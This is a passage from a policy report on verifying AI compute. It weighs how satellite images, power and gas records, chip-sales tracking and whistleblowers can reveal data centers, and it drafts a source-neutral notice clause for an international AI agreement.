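At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

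Most estimates are less exact. Epoch expects 80% of its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When it compared the cooling model with other evidence, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference figures. But Epoch had used the same figures to adjust the model, so the errors could be larger at a new site.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

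Epoch therefore combines as many sources as it can. For Abilene it had six, including direct reports of power capacity and its own models of the cooling and the chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings.

To convert megawatts into computing power, an analyst also has to know which chips are inside. Epoch often infers this from what the owner has been buying, which is impossible if nobody knows who owns the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number and type of chips. The Federation accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are still worth having.

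### How much of the world's AI computing has Epoch found?

The 15% coverage that Koopmanschap and Barten reported is out of date. Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Koopmanschap and Barten describe a share of chips, while Epoch measures computing capacity, which gives more weight to newer chips. But even the low end of Epoch's range is twice the older figure. In late November, the catalogue listed 96 data centers with 15.1 GW of IT capacity.

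Epoch usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and then looks for it; it found few of these sites by searching images of unfamiliar territory. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, which analysts recognised because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

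Permits supply details that images can't, such as each generator's capacity and the number of buildings still to come. Epoch AI warns that the publication of permits varies widely around the world, and that without them it can't forecast a site's development as far ahead.

Most of the catalogue is in the United States, although the fifth-largest site, at 473 MW, is in Malaysia. If a state controlled its press and closed its permit files, Epoch would lose many of the leads it depends on and would probably find less than 45% there. Intelligence agencies have other sources and might do better.

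The missing 55% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large data centers that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### How small a site can images reveal?

The best available estimate is that data centers above about 10 MW can be identified in satellite images. It comes from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to pick them out. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed the only four below 10 MW in the sample, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

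Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the test, so it is hard to know how much to trust the perfect score. If there were only ten, the classifier's true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% if there were 100. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

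The paper also doesn't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give analysts about 1,000 wrong addresses to check.

There is a physical reason to expect detection to become harder below about 10 MW, because smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else similar equipment appears |
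|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a strong clue that the building is a data centre.

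With the newer chips that Epoch expects at Shackelford, 10 MW of IT capacity would support about 26,000 H100-equivalents. If the detection limit stays at 10 MW, the largest site that tends to go undetected in images will have more computing power with each generation of chips.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images for tracking construction but considers them poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known. Koopmanschap and Barten would use them as a first filter for sites of 10 MW or more, then look for confirmation from other sources.

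### What on-site power hides and what it adds

A private power plant takes some or all of a data center's demand out of the utility's records. It also puts more equipment on the ground. How these effects balance depends on the arrangement:

| Power supply | What utility records would contain | What images might show |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | The full demand | Cooling, substation and backup generators |
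| Gas plant and grid | Part of the demand, or nothing until the grid connection starts | The same, plus turbines or engines |
| Off-grid | Nothing | Cooling, turbines or engines, and work on a gas pipeline |
| Co-location at an existing power station | Possibly only a fall in the station's supply to the grid | New buildings and cooling; the generators were already there |

Co-location is the hardest case to detect, because it can remove the utility record without adding a power plant for analysts to notice. Off-grid gas sites are easier to see, because a 130 MW site would need at least 31 engines of the size used at Shackelford, not counting spares. But the gas plant can be some distance from the computers, as xAI's is, so analysts have to search the surrounding area too.

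Substations can also help reveal private power, because a site must have another source if its cooling suggests much more demand than its substations can supply. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published a marked-up satellite image of Colossus 1 that showed an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. A third substation, visible in October 2025, was about the same size as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW of capacity, which roughly matched the utility's plans.

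In that case the comparison would have been inconclusive, because estimates of the site's power ranged from 200 to 500 MW and the planned grid supply was 300 MW. According to the utility, the company was already receiving 150 MW from the grid for Colossus 1 in May 2025, earlier than the NAACP's court papers suggest.

### Heat and exhaust

Generating power on site greatly increases the heat a data center releases. Suppose it uses 500 MW. On grid power, it gives off about 500 MW of heat. With gas engines at the US average efficiency of 37%, the whole site gives off:

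500 MW ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1,350 MW

The total heat is 2.7 times the heat from the computers alone, because the engines also give off waste heat. Fuel cells that are 49% to 57% efficient would bring the total to between 880 and 1,020 MW. They release very little nitrogen oxide, so heat would be a more useful signal than exhaust at a site powered by fuel cells.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, but don't say how large a data center must be to be found this way. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says it shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. This is a vendor's claim about a site whose location was already known. Computers in bitcoin mines give off heat just as those in AI data centers do, so heat alone can't show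 what the computers are doing.

The thermal evidence for gas plants at data centers is stronger, but it was collected from much closer range. Aerial thermal images of Colossus 1 in April 2025 showed individual running turbines, whose average capacity was about 12 MW. Observers also used aircraft or drones at Southaven and Vineland. These cases don't establish how small a gas plant a satellite could detect, and an uncooperative state can close its airspace.

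A thermal image records only one moment. According to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the cooling units on the first 50 MW building at Vineland were in place but cold in March 2026, five months after the building's reported start date. SynMax concluded that the building had no power yet, but the equipment may just have been off when the drone flew over. Repeated images could help settle the question.

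Some satellites also measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant in turbine exhaust. A plume could draw attention to an unknown gas plant, but it would be a poor guide to the plant's size because pollution controls vary widely, as they do between the two Southaven plants. A treaty body would need to test satellites on plants of known size before relying on them to find individual gas plants by their heat or exhaust.

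### What verification proposals say about power monitoring

In a 2024 paper, Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring as one of five methods a country can use without the other side's consent. The country could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate computing from the energy used. They expect the estimate to be coarse and perhaps useful only for detecting large violations. They also say that a country could evade the method by building a data center inside a power plant. American companies have since adopted similar arrangements for commercial reasons.

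Koopmanschap and Barten write that a state could avoid power monitoring at any scale by generating its own electricity, and that policies encouraging companies to bring their own generation "may normalize" this. A large gas plant with no grid connection and no obvious customer would attract suspicion in a country where such plants are rare, but in a country with a hundred of them, analysts would have to work out which ones supply undeclared computers.

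Even when a data center uses grid power, grid records may not be enough to identify it. A constant 10 MW demand could come from an AI data center, but also from a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a large hospital campus. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They value power monitoring mainly as a check on satellite images, since a site that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power, but off-grid supply removes this check.

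Scher and Thiergart also propose power monitoring, but they depend on it less because they would track the chips themselves. They worry that a state could spread a forbidden training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. With H100s and a PUE of 1.3, each site would need about 6.5 MW. That is below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked and far below the 50 or 75 MW thresholds in American grid rules.

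Baker and colleagues would measure power with sensors inside known data centers to check whether the declared computing adds up to the total. This works equally well with grid power, gas turbines or a reactor, but someone must first find the data center and get permission to install the sensors. To find hidden sites, they rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence than on satellite images, which they treat as a less robust supplement.

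### Counting chips

A private power plant doesn't change the number of chips a data center needs. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and their main components, so their production and sales records can show how many chips exist and who bought them. *An international AI slowdown is ready*, a 2026 essay, proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over these records and comparing the totals with the computing each country declares. Satellite images and electricity use would be an extra precaution. The plan needs chip-producing countries to cooperate, but it could still work if the country with the data centers refused.

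Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch had not traced roughly 4.5 million chips to a particular owner. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A million chips with the power needs of an H100 would require about 1.3 GW, including cooling. A single site of that size would be among the largest in the world and very hard to hide from satellites. The same chips could be split among 100 sites of 13 MW each, only slightly above the size that satellite images can reliably reveal. Images therefore make it harder to concentrate hidden computing at one site, while chip accounting limits the total amount that can be hidden.

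Wasil and colleagues also propose using customs and financial records. If a region imported many more chips than its declared data centers could use, investigators would have a reason to look there. These records could give earlier warning than images if the chips arrived before construction was far along, but they might identify only the buyer, not the site.

### People who know

Employees, contractors and neighbours can report an undeclared data center. In Memphis and Vineland, residents reported turbines or noise that officials had missed. Their reports had an effect because residents could talk to journalists, lawyers and regulators. In a more repressive country, residents might notice the same things but be afraid to report them.

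Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. They also suggest regular in-person interviews, since a determined government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors.

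On-site power increases the number of people who know about a site, because workers have to deliver and service the generators and connect the gas. Many of them would work for outside companies and might be less loyal to the project than the AI developer's own staff, though they might not know what the computers were for.

### Deliberately hidden sites

The 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. With H100s and a PUE of 1.3, these sites would need 13 to 130 MW. A rule with a 75 MW threshold would require notice of the larger ones, but a state could break the rule and might not be caught.

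This conclusion is tentative. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as "under-investigated", and intelligence agencies may have abilities that they don't publish. *Additional research for Plan A*, which accompanies a scenario about how to prevent and detect covert AI projects, also reports "substantial uncertainty" about its own model of such projects.

Off-grid power probably makes the smaller sites in this range easier to hide and the larger ones harder. A 13 MW site could run on one trailer-mounted turbine, or on a few piston engines like those at many factories. At 130 MW, the state would have to hide dozens of engines and roughly 29,000 dekatherms of gas a day, along with the computers.

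### Construction images are not advance notice

The earliest sign of a project that satellites can record is usually land clearing, by which time the builder has chosen the site and may have ordered the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists traced the development of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 3, 2024 show two fenced construction yards and some storage units, more than five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15.

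Someone looking at the May image would have had little reason to suspect a data center, because the yards could have belonged to almost any project. The most distinctive features appear late. In the Federation's list of construction stages, cooling equipment and substations come after the roof and walls, just before final testing. Generators can also appear late. At Shackelford, five buildings were going up before satellite images showed any engines. An analyst with no other lead may therefore identify a data center only months before it starts operating.

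The warning would be shorter still in an existing building, where there may be no land clearing or new roof to see. xAI went from a lease to running computers at Colossus 1 in about five months.

Images are much more useful when someone has already declared the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear nearly complete until August. The company had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026. A treaty partner that had received notice could have used free or inexpensive images to see that the original date was unrealistic.

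## How could a notice rule be written so that the source of power does not matter?

A source-neutral notice rule counts a data center's whole capacity, whether the electricity comes from the grid, rented turbines or a neighboring power station. Its drafters have to choose a measure of size, which determines which sites must report, and a reporting deadline. The measure could be planned IT capacity, total power supply, or the number or speed of the chips. The deadline could depend on whichever of several events happens first, such as an air-permit application or an order for generators.

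### Planned IT capacity

The European Union already bases a reporting duty on IT capacity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centers with at least 500 kW of "installed information technology power demand". It defines this as the combined nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. An off-grid data center must report on the same terms as any other, because the threshold doesn't depend on the source of the electricity. At 1 to 1.3 kW per chip, 500 kW can power about 385 to 500 H100s.

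The regulation doesn't provide advance notice. Operators report by May 15 each year on the previous calendar year, so a new data center's first report is due about four and a half to 16 and a half months after it opens, depending on the opening date.

The reports are about energy efficiency. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) lists floor area, data traffic, water use and waste heat among their contents. Operators must also give the month when the site started running and measure the energy from backup generators separately, which would help an AI inspector. An official could discover that a site had run mainly on its "backup" generators, though only after the end of the year. The measure of server performance is less useful and would probably reveal little about AI chips, because it relies on a benchmark whose values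 operators can look up by CPU model.

A second definition in the regulation, "rated" IT load, would suit advance notice better. It is the largest computing load, in kilowatts, that the building's power and cooling systems can support. A builder knows this figure from the design, before choosing any chips. The European Commission accepts it only when an operator can't determine the installed figure, but a notice rule could make it the main measure. Other countries could check the declared number against the cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of check is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4.

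Builders might object that the notice would reveal their plans to competitors and landowners. The EU protects commercial secrets by keeping each site's data confidential and publishing only totals and averages. The largest size class in the public data, "very large", covers everything above 10 MW, so it would include both an 11 MW data center and a 1.4 GW campus. The Commission and the host country can see the data for each site, and a treaty could give its own inspectors similar access.

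Confidential filing answers most of this objection, but the residents who reported turbines or noise in Memphis and Vineland could not have checked a confidential notice. A leak could also hurt a builder who is still buying land. That part of the objection remains, although a builder could reduce the risk by securing the main site before signing anything else.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) would amend the EU rules to establish a rating scheme for data centers. The text was a draft in March, and the Commission had not yet adopted it.

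### Total power supply

A threshold on total power supply would cover the grid connection, on-site generators and any power from neighbouring plants. The 300 MW data center that takes only 60 MW from the grid would exceed a 75 MW threshold. Outsiders can also check total supply more easily than IT capacity, since air permits, gas records and satellite images provide evidence about generators.

A notice rule would do better to count the most power a data center could draw at one time from all its sources together than to add up the capacity of each source. A 40 MW data center with a 40 MW grid connection and 40 MW of diesel generators would then count as 40 MW, whatever the owner calls the generators. Adding up the sources would give 80 MW, twice what the data center can use. Leaving out backup generators would correct the total, but an owner could then exclude its main generators by calling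 them "backup".

A rule that covered every large power consumer would produce many false alarms from smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data center.

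The simplest solution is to require notice only for buildings meant to house computing equipment, so that a hospital wouldn't have to file just because it is large. This works for honest builders, but an agency looking for dishonest ones would still have to investigate factories.

A megawatt threshold would also require reports from many ordinary cloud data centers that do no AI work. Scher and Thiergart cited a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI computing, though the share has probably fallen since. The agency could rule these sites out quickly if operators had to state in the notice what kind of chips they would use.

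### Chips and computing speed

A threshold on computing is closer to what an AI agreement would regulate. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. A related provision on foreign customers gives the test for a cluster: the machines must be in a single data center, be connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

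To convert that speed into chips, Scher and colleagues give the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

With a PUE of 1.3, a data center of that size needs about 131 to 171 MW. But the order's test doesn't specify 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so roughly 50,500 chips would be enough if 8-bit operations were counted.

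Whether a rule measures chip speed with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers could have mattered at Colossus 1. In August 2024, the site had 105 MW of turbines and an 8 MW substation, enough to run about 67,000 to 87,000 H100s. That is below the threshold with 16-bit numbers and above it with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so both measurements give the same result.

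President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A 2026 order, EO 14409, expands voluntary oversight of advanced AI models but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Proposed treaties use a wide range of thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they reviewed specify a threshold. Three of those four include a limit on the number of chips or their speed: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table converts their limits into H100s, assuming 16-bit numbers, 1 to 1.3 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.3.

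| Threshold | H100s | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.02–0.03 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues: licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 | 0.13–0.17 MW |
| EU: yearly report from 500 kW of IT capacity | 385–500 | 0.65 MW |
| Aguirre: licence above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1.3–1.7 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 13–17 MW |
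| Texas Senate Bill 6: grid rules from 75 MW | 44,000–58,000 | 75 MW |
| Executive Order 14110: report from 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 131–171 MW |
| Aguirre: ban above 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 131–171 MW |

No power-based rule could cover 16 H100s, which need less than 30 kW. Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the number of chips because of how long illegal training would take. Running at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the total at which the draft treaty starts to monitor a training run. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty bans it. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very hard to find.

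A limit set in chips or computing speed also remains useful as hardware becomes more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, hardware that needs 10 MW today would need about 2.4 MW in three years, and a megawatt threshold would have to fall by the same proportion to cover the same amount of computing. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI expects for Shackelford, 10²⁰ operations per second would need only about 39 MW of IT capacity.

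Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three a year, according to one estimate. A threshold based on the number of chips would therefore also need regular revision.

The main drawback of counting chips is that builders may choose them late. Under the draft treaty, a country must send its first register of chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it every 90 days. It must also give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move. Requiring approval would be a strong control on a new data center, but the building could be almost finished by the time the country gave notice.

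### The first of several events

The rule could require a builder to give notice at the first of a grid request, an air-permit application, a gas contract or a generator order. A site that avoids one of these usually needs another, so an off-grid site can trigger the rule without contacting a utility.

These four events still leave gaps. At Colossus 1, the air-permit application came about five months after computing started. xAI also rented many of the site's turbines, which a rule that mentioned only orders might not have covered. A data center beside an existing power station may need no new gas supply or generators. The list should therefore also include rentals, contracts for electricity, and the purchase or lease of land. With a 14-day deadline, the lease of the Colossus 1 site would have required a notice by April 5, 2024, about four months before computing started.

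The company that plans a data center often isn't the one that takes the step triggering the duty to give notice, as the air-permit applications by VoltaGrid and MZX Tech show. The duty has to cover steps taken by anyone acting for the project, or the company could avoid it by hiring someone else to sign the contracts.

Filing a notice should be cheap, because builders need most of the same facts for permits and contracts. A waiting period would be far more expensive. By SemiAnalysis' lower revenue estimate, each month of delay would cost a 100 MW site $83 million to $100 million. If builders can keep working after they file, cost is a weak objection to the rule for large sites.

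Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Lowering the notice threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would therefore mean at least seven times as many filings, many of them from small companies and universities.

### Making suppliers report

A builder can ignore a notice rule, but it still has to buy from other companies. If suppliers also report, the agency can look for sites that have received deliveries but whose builders have not given notice.

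Reports from gas suppliers would cover nearly every off-grid site that runs on gas, including those with fuel cells. A 75 MW plant using the most efficient Bloom cells needs at least 10,800 dekatherms a day, so a threshold of 10,000 dekatherms a day would include it. Covering a 13 MW plant would require a threshold below 1,900 dekatherms a day, which would also cover many more factories. The false-alarm objection still applies to gas reports, because the supplier may not know what the customer does with the electricity.

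Generator makers and rental companies could report the delivery address whenever one site receives more than, say, 10 MW of generators within a year. A single 16 MW trailer-mounted turbine would trigger a report. In Southaven, the first three turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, at least three months before computing began, so a report due within two weeks of delivery would have given some warning. Resellers would need to report too, because the first buyer may never use the generators.

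Reports from chip sellers would produce the fewest false alarms. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could then check samples of these records, which would reveal less about each company's customers than handing over the full set. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, though buyers might use shell companies to hide their purchases.

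Generator reports are probably the best addition for a national agency, because the number of suppliers is manageable and the reports can arrive before the chips do. Chip reports are better for measuring how much computing a site has.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how each design handles four situations that have already caused trouble or could easily do so.

| Situation | IT capacity | Total power supply | First event | Chips or speed |
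|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented trailer turbines | Covered | Covered if rented machines count | Covered if renting counts as an event | Covered, but perhaps late |
| Power plant across a border | Covered where the computers are | Missed if only on-site power counts | Missed if events abroad don't count | Covered, but perhaps late |
| Backup generators as the main supply | Covered | Missed if the rule leaves out backups | Covered by the generator order | Covered, but perhaps late |
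| Power plant before any tenant | Possibly nothing to report yet | Early notice, perhaps a false alarm | Early notice, perhaps a false alarm | Nothing until someone chooses chips |

Measuring IT capacity works well in the first three cases because it doesn't depend on the power plant. In the border case, it also determines which country must report. If the plant and the computers in the Southaven case were in different countries, the country with the computers would file the notice, which would have to identify the plant in the other country.

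The last case is harder because a developer with turbines and no customer may not know how many computers the site will hold, if any. The developer may still have no customer a year later, as at Project Matador, or sign one within months, as at Homer City. A provisional notice would put such a project on record without treating it as a data center, and the developer would have to update the notice when it signed a customer.

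### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any government proposal or treaty draft. Under it, a site's IT capacity and chips determine whether it must report, and the first triggering event determines when.

> Anyone planning a data center with an IT capacity of at least 10 MW, or with computing equipment equal to at least 10,000 H100s, must notify the authority of the country where the computers will be. This applies whatever supplies the power and wherever the generators are. The notice is due within 14 days after anyone acting for the project first applies or signs a contract for land, power, fuel, permits, generators or computing equipment. Neighbouring sites under common control, and distant sites that train models together, count as one data center. Anyone building a power plant to attract a data center must file a provisional notice and update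 it within 14 days of signing a customer.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "an IT capacity of at least 10 MW" | This is the most the building can support, not what the first phase will use. Satellite images can probably reveal sites of this size, so other countries can check the notices. |
| "equal to at least 10,000 H100s" | Efficient chips can't escape the rule by using less power. At Shackelford's expected ratio, this much computing needs only about 3.9 MW. |
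| "the country where the computers will be" | One country is clearly responsible if the power plant is across a border. |
| "whatever supplies the power and wherever the generators are" | Rented turbines, "backup" generators and off-site plants make no difference. |
| "the first application or contract" | The builder can't wait for a late permit. Leases and rentals count as contracts. |
| "by anyone acting for the project" | A subsidiary or power company can't sign the contracts to avoid the duty. |
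| "land, power, fuel, permits, generators or computing equipment" | "Power" includes both a grid request and a deal with a neighbouring power station. |
| "Neighbouring sites under common control" | A builder can't divide a campus into blocks below the threshold. |
| "distant sites that train models together" | Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each count as 100,000. |
| "provisional notice" | A power plant without a tenant goes on record early, with a warning that no data center may follow. |

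The word "planning" would cause disputes. A developer that holds options on ten pieces of land but intends to use only one would have to file ten notices or claim that it wasn't yet "planning" a data center at any of them. The clause about distant sites would also be hard to enforce, because owners can link data centers after they open. Scher and colleagues try to address this by counting chips as one cluster if their combined connections exceed 25 gigabits per second or if they are used for the same task.

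The clause binds builders, so a treaty would also have to require each government to pass the notices on. The penalties would need to be large compared with the revenue from an AI data center, or a company might decide to pay them instead of giving notice.

The next table applies the EU rule, the executive order, the draft treaty and the sample clause to three real sites, as if each rule had been in force there.

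| Rule | Colossus 1: computing from August 2024 | Vineland: first computing in November 2025 | Shackelford: no sign of computing by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting | By May 15, 2025, about 9 months after | By May 15, 2026, about 6 months after | Nothing yet |
| Executive Order 14110 | Uncertain at first; depends on how Commerce counted chips and planned growth | Probably nothing at first | Covered, because the plan is far above the threshold |
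| Scher and colleagues | At least 14 days before the chips moved in | At least 14 days before | At least 14 days before |
| Sample clause | By April 5, 2024, about 4 months before | By early 2025, at least 7 months before | More than a year before |

The date for Vineland assumes the builder had a contract for the land when construction began in early 2025. For Colossus 2, the land purchase would have required notice by about March 21, 2025, seven to ten months before computing began.

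### Would the notices create a target list?

A list of the location and size of every large AI data center would be valuable to spies, saboteurs and foreign armed forces. Scher and colleagues want chips in known facilities partly because other countries could then disable them more easily if a government broke the treaty. A government might refuse to supply the list for that reason.

The largest sites have already lost most of their secrecy, as Epoch AI's public catalogue shows. Arms control also offers a precedent for sharing such information privately. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and kept the details classified. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could start with a similar confidential exchange for AI, held annually and including the locations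 and capacities of data centers.

The objection is stronger for government computers. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule covering all medium and large data centers could include those that run classified networks, which governments may not want foreigners to inspect. But an exemption for military sites would leave out some of the projects that other countries worry about most. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. If a government has already put one there, no notice rule solves the problem well.

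### Does chip tracking make power-based notice unnecessary?

Scher and Thiergart, who would rely mainly on tracking chips, doubt that power use would reveal a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s. Hundreds of existing data centers could power a cluster that size. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an output of tens of megawatts or more, so a government might not need to build a new power plant to run one. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips. Inspectors who found an undeclared data center would have to look for AI chips anyway.

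These are good reasons not to rely on power records to find a hidden project. The sample clause doesn't solve the problem, because a government that intends to cheat won't file a notice. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if all new chips go into monitored facilities, the search for hidden computing only has to cover the chips that existed when the agreement began.

Chip tracking gives weaker early warning. Under the draft treaty's 14-day rule, inspectors might learn where the chips are going only after the building is ready to house them. Inspectors may need months to arrange access and install the power sensors and network devices that Baker and colleagues describe. Some of that equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that rival governments would trust.

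Chip tracking also depends on an agreement with the main producers, while a country can require notice of data centers on its own territory without one. Scher and Thiergart conclude that agreements would probably benefit from monitoring both construction and chips. Their objection is therefore a good reason not to make a notice rule the main defence against cheating, but the rule is still needed.
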